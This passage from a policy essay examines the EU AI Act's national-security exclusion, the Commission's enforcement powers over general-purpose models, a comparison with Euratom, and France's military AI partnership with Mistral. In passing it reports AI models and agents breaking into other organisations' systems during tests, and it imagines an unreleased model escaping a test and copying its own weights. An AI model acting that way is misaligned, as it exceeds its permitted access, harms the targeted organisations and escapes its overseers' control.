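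| Military version passed to police | Outside the Act for the original sale | Police must make it comply |
| Civil version used by an intelligence service | Must comply for the civil market | Outside the Act |

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, expects suppliers with both civilian and national-security customers to need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 doesn't seem to require this, because an army may use a system that complies. A second version would make sense only if the army wanted something that the Act forbids or makes expensive, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems only for national security would be profitable.

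*Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil-liberties group Statewatch, points out that the Act also doesn't apply to police who use an AI system for national security. If the force in the example used the system to look for terrorists instead of ranking emergency calls, it might not have to make the system comply.

### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A system is the product that someone builds around a model. The main exclusion in Article 2(3) and Recital 24 both mention only "AI systems". By contrast, Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Articles 2(6) and 2(8), on scientific research and on testing before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models".

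The drafting history makes the difference less likely to be an oversight. Slovenia's 2021 text mentioned only systems in all these exclusions, because the rules on general-purpose models did not exist yet. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations and extended the two research exclusions to cover models, but they did not extend the security exclusion. On a literal reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model only to armies would therefore still have the Act's duties for developers of such models.

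A member state would have two good replies. First, the general reservation at the start of Article 2(3) protects national powers over security "in any event" and isn't limited to AI systems, so a defence ministry could argue that EU officials may not demand documents about its secret model. Second, if the ministry built the model itself and kept it, nobody would have placed it on the market. The first reply might well succeed for a model that a contractor trained on classified data, but it would be weak for a commercial model that an army uses.

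The exclusion makes little practical difference for most frontier models. Developers such as OpenAI and Mistral sell general-purpose models to civil customers, so they have to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's powers over such models apply, even if they also sell to armies. The exclusion would matter if a developer trained a powerful model only for defence customers.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

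In October 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's highest court ruled that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security. The Court of Justice was deciding a challenge by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net to French rules that required telecommunications companies to keep data about their customers' communications.

As Vogiatzoglou explains, the Court separated what a state does itself from what it requires companies to do. EU law may not apply when an intelligence service intercepts a signal with its own equipment, but it does apply when the service orders a phone company to store everyone's location, because the order regulates a business subject to EU law. In 2021 the governments tried to avoid this distinction by proposing a broad exclusion in a draft privacy law for electronic communications, and the AI Act has almost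 the same wording. Its phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that the Act doesn't cover a private company running an AI system for an intelligence service.

Vogiatzoglou argues that this goes against the case law, which ranks above the Act. Constantino and van der Linden use the same judgment to argue only that the treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security. This narrower claim is easier to defend because the Court was deciding how far an existing privacy law applied, and did not say that every security use of every technology must be regulated. Legislators may leave a subject out of a new law even if the treaty would have let them include it.

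But the case law can still limit the exclusion. The Court interprets security exceptions to EU law strictly, so it might read "exclusively" literally and reject a government's claim that an ordinary policing tool is for national security. Other EU laws also remain in force. If an intelligence service runs an AI system on passenger records that an airline collected, data-protection law and the EU's charter of rights can apply because a private company is involved. The service would then have to respect privacy, though the AI Act's rules on matters such as testing and human oversight would not apply to it.

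*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) asks whether judgments about phone and internet data extend to AI. The Court is not known to have ruled on Article 2(3), so the provision's effect is uncertain. Meanwhile, the Commission and national authorities have to interpret it, and they may do so differently.

### National security and public security

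Even a strict court would have trouble separating national security from public security, which EU law can regulate. In 2020 the Court of Justice defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The definition of public security is very similar. Vogiatzoglou cites one EU regulation in which it involves a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, including the working of institutions and the survival of the population. Terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under either definition.

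The Court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and how immediate a threat is. The general risk of disorder or crime, even serious crime, is a matter of public security. In the later SpaceNet case, the Court said that a threat to national security must be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time. A credible warning of an attack on a particular railway station next week would probably meet that test, but the constant possibility of terrorism somewhere in Europe probably would not.

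This test suits an order with fixed start and end dates, but it's of little use to a software company, which can't know in advance what kind of threat its police customer will face. ECNL notes that the company also wouldn't build separate products for investigating a bomb threat and a drug gang.

Governments also have a reason to stretch the term "national security". In 2018 Spain cited it when refusing to show the campaign group Civio the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The Spanish Supreme Court rejected that argument seven years later, in 2025, and ordered the government to give access. The refusal predates the AI Act, but it shows that a government can claim national security for software unrelated to defence or intelligence. Prabu and Wisniak also fear that Hungary could invoke the exclusion to justify using facial recognition on people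 at Pride events, though they accept that it had not done so when they wrote.

Lawyers disagree about how much damage the exemptions will do. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that they will have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussels answered that oversight usually starts after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot bring a complaint. The BOSCO case supports both views, because the court corrected the government, but only after years in which nobody outside could check the program.

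### Whether the exclusion is a form of securitization

On one view, Article 2(3) is evidence that the EU kept AI within ordinary politics and regulated it like other products, since a government that saw AI as a threat to its survival would hardly leave armies and intelligence services out of its main AI law. It is as if Congress had passed the civil chapter of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and left out the chapter on weapons. The way the EU made the law also fits this view, since the governments and the Parliament bargained over it for more than two years and courts can review the result.

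But Congress had the power to write both chapters. The Commission has few powers over defence, and Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, describes it as having deliberately kept military AI out of its proposal. The absence of a weapons chapter therefore reflects the EU's limited powers more than its officials' view of how dangerous AI was. Treaty limits on those powers can't be the whole explanation, though, because South Korea has no such treaty and wrote a similar exclusion into its own AI law.

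Critics see Article 2(3) as an example of securitization because it exempts the gravest uses of AI, such as choosing military targets and mass surveillance, from rules that apply to a hospital's triage software. Statewatch argues that the Act relies on claims of urgency and emergency to justify weaker rights, as governments did in the "war on terror", until exceptions become normal practice.

Its evidence is stronger for other parts of the Act. Police normally need permission before they use live facial recognition in public, but in an urgent case they can start at once and ask for permission within 24 hours. That provision closely matches the theory, because officials point to an immediate danger to justify suspending a rule. Article 2(3), by contrast, has no time limit, and nobody has to identify a threat or persuade an audience before using it. The French demand to keep the exclusion "at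 all costs" was about protecting the government's own powers, although it sounds like the language of survival, and the representative made it to other ambassadors in a closed meeting. The most likely explanation for the exclusion is that European states had exempted national security from many ordinary rules long before AI, and then extended that arrangement to AI.

The member states can also reply that other laws still govern activity the AI Act excludes. Constantino and van der Linden give the Dutch intelligence service as an example. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 lets the service use algorithms only to protect national security and the democratic order, and requires accurate, complete data and trustworthy models. These duties may be much the same as those in the AI Act, in which case applying the AI Act as well would add little. All EU countries are also bound by the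 European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security.

This is a good answer for the Netherlands, but it leaves each country's citizens dependent on how good their own government's rules are. Constantino and van der Linden would prefer common standards for that reason. They are also pessimistic about relying on international law for military AI, since courts usually enforce it years after a war, if at all. ECNL makes the more practical argument that an army needs the AI Act's requirements at least as much as a hospital does, because they mostly ensure that a system is accurate, secure and does what its maker claims.

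Mügge argues instead that security enters the EU's rules even though the Commission tried to keep it out. Other scholars had noticed that governments use regulation as a security tool because private companies own so much of the relevant technology. Mügge adds that security reasoning also changes rules that officials once wrote for trade, competition or consumer safety. AI rules are especially open to this because so many of AI's abilities have both civil and military uses. If regulators treat every doubtful case as a security matter, security rules will cover a very wide range of products.

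Writing while the Act was still a draft, Mügge expected pressure on the EU's plans from two sides. Police in Europe wanted exceptions to the limits on facial recognition, and American strategists wanted the EU in a technological alliance against China, which would have left it less room to write its own rules. He said the struggle was undecided. European governments later won broad exceptions for the police, but the EU still passed a law quite unlike anything in the United States, so the alliance did not override its plans in the way he had thought possible.

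His conclusion is compatible with the view that the EU did not securitize AI in the stricter sense, because he deliberately uses a looser definition. He defines securitization as the degree to which people understand something, and may govern it, as relevant to security. The fight over facial recognition was clearly securitization by that definition, but the record on Article 2(3) doesn't show securitization by Buzan's.

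The exclusion is weak evidence of how EU governments viewed frontier AI. They added national security to the exclusion in the draft a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the later dispute was mainly about cameras, policing and border control. Their views on the most capable models are easier to find in the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators wrote after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent.

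## The European Union's civil regulation and its plans for its own models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to every company that offers one in the EU, wherever it trained the model. They are civil rules, and Article 2(3) leaves exclusively military and intelligence uses to the member states. But the dangers the rules cover include chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

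### The case for a published law

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, defended the Act on the day enforcement began. She said the most advanced models create "risks on an entirely new scale" and that "Europe anticipated this development", as quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In her view, the Act protects the public while giving companies legal certainty. By October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, she was arguing that the EU already had enough tools to deal with out-of-control AI systems, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

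The American directive of 12 June 2026, an unpublished letter to a single company, is a good test of her argument. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer can read its duties years in advance, and competitors with equally capable models have the same duties. The developer also has a practical reason to test for dangers while building a model, because officials may ask for the results.

Such a law can take too long to become enforceable. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first day on which it could fine the provider of a general-purpose model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, that day was still about three weeks away. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous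 AI Tests Regulators*. The complaint was fair in July, but the delay was a transition period that has now ended. Whether the Commission can act quickly enough in future depends on its powers and its staff.

### From designation to a fine

The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users (European Commission, *General-Purpose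 AI Models in the AI Act*). A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office, which does this work, to a model it may have missed.

A provider in this category must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. But nobody needs the Commission's permission to train or release a model.

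If the AI Office has doubts about a provider, it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If those fail, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

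Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from the expert panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that officials can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the provider's own employees. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would let it watch the tests.

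Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. These measures are worded as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. If the provider offers during talks to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

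Article 101 caps fines on providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings, hear its defence, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The 7% maximum given in some press reports comes from Article 99 and applies to banned practices. Article 101 also applies the 3% limit to refusing information or access, for which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* wrongly gives a limit of 1%. Lawfare calculates that a 3% fine would cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, more than €9 billion.

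The Commission can also act faster in an emergency. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, and it needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

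The contrast between European law and American emergency orders is therefore less sharp than Virkkunen's case implies. The EU has an emergency order too, although it published the conditions for using it beforehand. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. The Commission added them in a regulation meant to set out procedures for evaluations and fines. No court is known to have ruled on this.

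### What the Commission cannot reach

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development up to that point, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and a provider may indeed have to notify the Commission during training. But if an unreleased model escaped from a test, its developer could argue that the Act didn't yet apply. The Commission might reply that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and that an agent loose on the internet is in the real world. That would stretch the wording, since nobody planned to run the test there.

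Officials can enter a company's premises only to investigate products that the company builds on its own AI model, such as ChatGPT, or AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers that member governments negotiated to those in competition law, with access to premises, documents, employees and data. An inspector could seek to enter OpenAI's Dublin office to investigate ChatGPT, with a judge's permission where Irish law requires it, but could not use that power in San Francisco.

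The penalties also differ. A company that refuses an inspection of its chatbot can be charged up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. Article 101 briefly mentions daily penalties for model providers but lists only fines as sanctions, so a rich developer determined to hide a model might decide to pay the fine.

If the AI Office, rather than the US government, had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, and the Commission had already had its present powers, the office could have called Anthropic that day, demanded its safety tests and asked for access to the model. If officials had thought an attack was imminent, they could have issued an interim order to stop Anthropic offering Fable 5 in Europe. Because danger alone is not enough for such an order, they would also have needed evidence that Anthropic had broken the Act, perhaps by testing its safeguards badly. Anthropic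 could have answered that weaker models found the same software flaws.

A European order would have applied to everyone in the EU market, which is fairer than sorting users by nationality and much easier for a company to carry out. But it would have been less effective against an attacker outside Europe, who could have kept using Fable 5 while European companies lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

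### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives few details of how to do so. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies many of those details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Following the Code is voluntary, but it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't follow it have to show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

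A company that signs this chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the levels of risk it considers unacceptable and what it will do as a model approaches them. For each model, it also writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The European Commission has providers file both documents, notifications and incident reports through a secure platform.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine:

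- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

These are close to AISI's main subjects, and at least the first is familiar in arms control. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents. A provider has two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

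Each company still sets its own limits under the Code, a weakness British MPs also found in developers' promises not to release unsafe models. But in Europe an official reads the promise and can demand the evidence behind it. The Commission can also monitor whether a company that signs keeps to the Code, and it counts the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

### The requests of August 2026

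The Commission used its new powers within the first month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. These included Chinese companies, according to Arab 48. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the recipients, and its spokesman said the questions concerned safety and security, as well as copyright.

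Most of the companies may have received only questions about copyright, which would make the first large use of the EU's powers over dangerous models mainly a copyright inquiry. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. It says the copyright set went to more than 30 companies, which had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. The safety set went to an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about physical security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

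The safety questions were more pointed. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because of their models' attacks on other companies. Virkkunen told companies not to put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous. Narayan gave developers much the same advice in London in October, but the European Commission, Virkkunen's institution, can order a model off the market.

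In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure facilities for testing models. By 11 October it was reviewing the companies' replies to its information requests. Such a request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission is not known to have opened formal proceedings, ordered a model off the market or fined a provider by early December.

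Staffing is a more serious reason for doubt than the lack of fines after four months. The unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives another count, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on safety. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the office had too few resources for its tasks. The EU was adding 38 people to the office at the end of July, according to Fortune (2026).

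Before August, the AI Office had also struggled to get access to some frontier models, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen responded that access would become compulsory that month. That settles the legal question, but a right to examine a model's weights is useful only to people who know what to look for. The AI Office was still building its laboratory, while Britain's AISI had three years' experience of testing models but no right to demand them.

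### The comparison with Euratom

The Commission has supervised one dangerous technology, nuclear power, for far longer. In 1957 six countries signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to develop civil nuclear energy together. The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use.

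Plant operators declare the technical features of their installations and keep records of their material. The Commission's own inspectors can at any time access all the places, data and people they need. If someone refuses, the president of the Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel the inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and ask for the Court's approval afterwards.

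The Community also owns all special fissile materials under safeguards, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. This differs from state ownership under the American Act of 1946, because the chapter on property in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives anyone who properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and other treaty duties. An electricity company can therefore burn fuel that it doesn't own. Public ownership of AI models on the same terms would change little for developers, and the inspections would affect them much more.

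| | Euratom Treaty | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Community owns special fissile materials | Developers own their models |
| Records | Plant features and accounts of material | Technical documents, risk assessments and incident reports |
| Access | Inspectors enter plants at all times | Officials test models on request, and visit premises only over certain AI systems |
| Refusal | A court or Commission order compels entry | The Commission can fine a model provider |
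| Severest sanction | Loss of the material | Removal of the model from the EU market |
| Defence | Exempts material in special processing for defence needs or, after that, in military stores | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes |

The AI Act most resembles the Euratom Treaty in how it divides responsibility. Under both laws, the Commission supervises companies that use a dangerous technology for civil purposes, while member states retain control of military uses. France could build nuclear weapons while belonging to Euratom, just as it can use military AI because the AI Act exempts it. Both laws also rely first on records, which officials can check. This approach is closer to the civil provisions of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 than to its weapons provisions.

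The comparison with nuclear material fails because AI models are harder to track and assess than plutonium. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Plutonium's properties are also known, while tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. Chips would be easier to count than models, but neither the Act's designation rules nor the Code gives the EU any ownership of chips.

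Geography matters even more, because Euratom's inspectors can visit plants in Europe, while the most capable AI models are mostly trained in the United States and China. Euratom's powers apply as soon as someone sets up a plant, but the Commission's strongest powers over AI begin when a company offers a model to Europeans. Euratom can also put a company that breaks the rules under outside management for up to four months, which the Commission cannot do to OpenAI or Mistral.

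### Gigafactories and European models

Under the AI Act, the Commission can keep a model out of Europe but can't make a foreign company supply one. The EU's plans for technological sovereignty are partly meant to reduce its dependence on foreign models. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" at the Paris summit in February 2025. Each would be a data centre with around 100,000 advanced chips, built with public and private money and large enough to train very large models.

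The Commission compared the plan to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements and commits it to publishing its results, which makes it almost the opposite of the new Manhattan Project that American advisers had recommended to Congress. The gigafactories would give researchers and companies computing power and let them decide what to build. Even if one of those companies later sold a model to an army, the plan would not be a state programme for military use. None of the gigafactories is known to have produced a frontier model by early December 2026.

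The Commission also applies a Cloud Sovereignty Framework to its own purchasing, scoring cloud suppliers on matters such as their exposure to foreign law and their dependence on foreign components. An issue of the European Court of Auditors' *ECA Journal* (2026) carries both an article on the framework and an interview with Virkkunen headed "I want this continent to become an AI Continent". Her slogan is industrial, but the framework also addresses the security question of whether a foreign government could cut off a service.

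Later plans brought the two subjects closer together. The Technological Sovereignty Package covers the industrial side, and in July 2026 the Commission added an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Von der Leyen has spoken about the pace of AI development and about access to AI as a form of geopolitical power. Her idea about access resembles Kendall's argument in Britain that a country needs something to bargain with. It had become more persuasive in June, when Lutnick's letter cut off all users of Fable 5, including those in Europe.

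### Whether industrial language had become security language

The AI Act contains little security language. Article 1 names no enemy and describes the Act's purpose as improving the EU's internal market and encouraging trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. The Act's main term for the most serious dangers is "systemic risk", which fits the risk grammar that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in American civil departments.

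Officials' speeches in 2026 were different. Virkkunen described the Act in terms of security threats, even though it is a product law. On 24 August she warned that hostile actors were ready to exploit AI and presented the Act as a safeguard against them (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). She later said that the present risks were mostly in cybersecurity, but that terrorists might get hold of powerful models or someone might use one to develop biological weapons.

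But she asked for nothing exceptional. The Commission's powers took effect on a date legislators had set in 2024, so the attacks of summer 2026 can't explain why it had them. The attacks may explain why the Commission sent some of its first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is at most weak evidence of securitization under Floyd's test. The copyright questions it sent at the same time did not concern survival.

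The change is clearer in the plans for chips, cloud services and European models. European officials used to justify such spending mainly by the need for growth and competition with American companies, but by 2026 they also cited the danger of being cut off. This is security language in Mügge's loose sense but not by Buzan's stricter definition, because a subsidy for a data centre is an ordinary measure that governments can debate, amend or reject.

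## France's case for a national AI industry with the armed forces as a customer

French leaders wanted European models well before Lutnick's letter cut off Fable 5. They believed a country is secure only if it has AI companies, computers and electricity that no foreign government can switch off. Britain hired scientists to test models from abroad, and the EU wrote rules for selling them. France backed Mistral AI, which trains its own models, and made the armed forces one of the company's customers.

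### The argument for owning the technology

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, made the argument in an October 2026 column for *Le Monde*, covered in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He was answering "serious people" in Europe who would let the United States and China pay for frontier models while Europeans built applications on top, as they had done with the internet. Mensch replied that nobody owned the internet's protocols, whereas a closed model has an owner, and the model determines what any application built on it can do. The owner can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access without notice. His example was the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended without anyone consulting Europeans.

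Mensch sells the alternative he recommends. The June shutdown supports his argument about closed models, but his opponents had suggested relying on open models made by others. Nobody can switch off a copy of Alibaba's Qwen that a French company already runs on its own machines. He answers them better when he predicts that Europe would end up with "second tier export versions", since a foreign developer can always withhold its next model.

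Critics of sovereign AI object to the cost. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, commissioned research that put the EU's bill at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA has a stake in the debate, as Mensch does, because its members would lose European customers. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester with no such obvious stake, warned that sovereign AI can be slower to introduce because skilled staff are scarce and buyers misunderstand what makes infrastructure sovereign. Mensch thinks the price is worth paying because Europe would otherwise spend trillions of euros on licences, a much larger and much vaguer figure than CCIA's.

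### Foreign money and nuclear electricity

At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, which he described as private money from France and abroad in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Most of it was for data centres, and €30 billion to €50 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). The Canadian investment firm Brookfield planned to invest another €20 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*. Together, the Emirates and Brookfield would provide between just under half and nearly two-thirds of the total.

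Macron said the sum was proportionate to Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for data centres. That is roughly true per person, but relative to the size of the economy, the French figure is about twice as large.

The state itself spent far less. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), estimated that the government had put about €1.3 billion into the first phase of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and criticised it for tracking the money poorly. The full audit report, published on Vie publique, gives a figure of €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025. The auditors credited the first phase with getting research centres, public computing facilities and start-ups going, but found progress in defence and security less clear. Research continued to receive generous public funding, with €360 million for nine university clusters, according to the Ministère de la Culture.

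Macron's best offer to investors was electricity. He told them that nuclear power supplied more than 75% of French electricity, that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and that officials had found 35 sites for data centres. He answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". The Emirati investment included a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use just under nine terawatt-hours a year at full power. The exported electricity could run about ten of these, but France's neighbours would then have to replace what they had been buying.

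French law applies to any data centre in France, but if an Emirati fund owns the building and an American company runs its models there, France is hardly less dependent in Mensch's sense. Macron welcomed American, Chinese and Indian partners, and when he urged European companies to buy European, he said that Americans, Chinese and Indians also preferred a good product made at home. He didn't present the investment as a defence against anyone, though his defence ministry spoke very differently the following year.

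### What the state gives Mistral and what it could refuse

Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has put money into the company, but the government helps it mainly as a customer. Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the government's digital directorate ran a trial of Mistral Medium, one of the company's closed models, for several ministries until June 2026. France and Germany also planned a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP for 2026 to 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*.

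Foreign investors own a large part of Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, became its largest shareholder in September 2025 with a stake of about 11%, and other investors include Nvidia and American venture capital firms. Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) notes that the defence ministry praised Mistral for giving France sovereign control over its tools but disregarded the company's ties to Nvidia.

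An investor from outside Europe needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive field, or to hold more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted one, the same threshold as in Britain's National Security and Investment Act. AI has been on the list of critical technologies since 2020. ASML's stake in Mistral was too small to need approval, and the minister is not known to have used the power against any other investor in the company. The power would matter most if an American company tried to buy Mistral outright, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

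### The defence ministry's AI agency and its supercomputer

France's defence ministry, the Ministère des Armées, set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. Until then the different services had pursued their own projects with little coordination, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026). ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* describes the agency's purpose as letting France master military AI without depending on other powers. Under a ministry instruction, AMIAD's director answers to a committee chaired by the minister.

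The agency had 105 staff in January 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du directeur de l'Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025), and AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* gives a target of 300 by the end of 2026. ActuIA reports a budget of €300 million for the agency, while Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* gives €130 million for the ministry's whole AI strategy in 2024, with a plan to double it by the end of the current military spending law. The two figures may cover different periods.

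AMIAD needed a classified computer to train models on classified documents. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées ordered one from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange, and called it the most powerful classified machine for AI in Europe (Ministère des Armées, 2024). The computer, named Asgard, stands at Mont-Valérien, just west of Paris, and has no internet connection. Only French citizens with clearance for defence secrets may maintain it. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) dates its inauguration to early September 2025. By June 2026 AMIAD was using Asgard to train models on the ministry's classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026).

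Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister, said in January 2025 that he wanted to use Mistral's products. According to the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD signed a memorandum with the company in March, at an event where Lecornu also promised €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, the military engineering school near Paris. The ministry and Mistral concluded a framework agreement on 16 December and made it public on 8 January 2026.

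The armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral runs for three years and gives the armed forces, every part of the ministry and some public bodies access to the company's models, software and services. The public bodies include the Atomic Energy Commission, as Reuters reported in The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral adapts its models to the forces' own data and runs them on French infrastructure. Neither side has disclosed the price, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*.

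Observers first expected routine uses, such as transcribing speech, translating and searching documents. Army Recognition saw the immediate value in staff work rather than in automating lethal action. But in April Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) announced joint research on robotics and on AI built into equipment. Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026) reported that by October the work included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling Pendragon, AMIAD's project for an autonomous combat unit of 75 drones and ground robots. In June the ministry had invited journalists to see Pendragon identify targets and fire automatically. None of this needs to comply with the AI Act, because France and its allies in the Council had kept exclusively military systems out of it.

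The French character of these projects has been a drawback in Brussels. France sought but failed to get EU money for Arcadia, a command system that Mistral is working on with the arms manufacturers Thales and Safran. The project looked too typically French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The Polish or Spanish government may see reliance on a French command system as another foreign dependence.

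### Defence AI as an essential security interest

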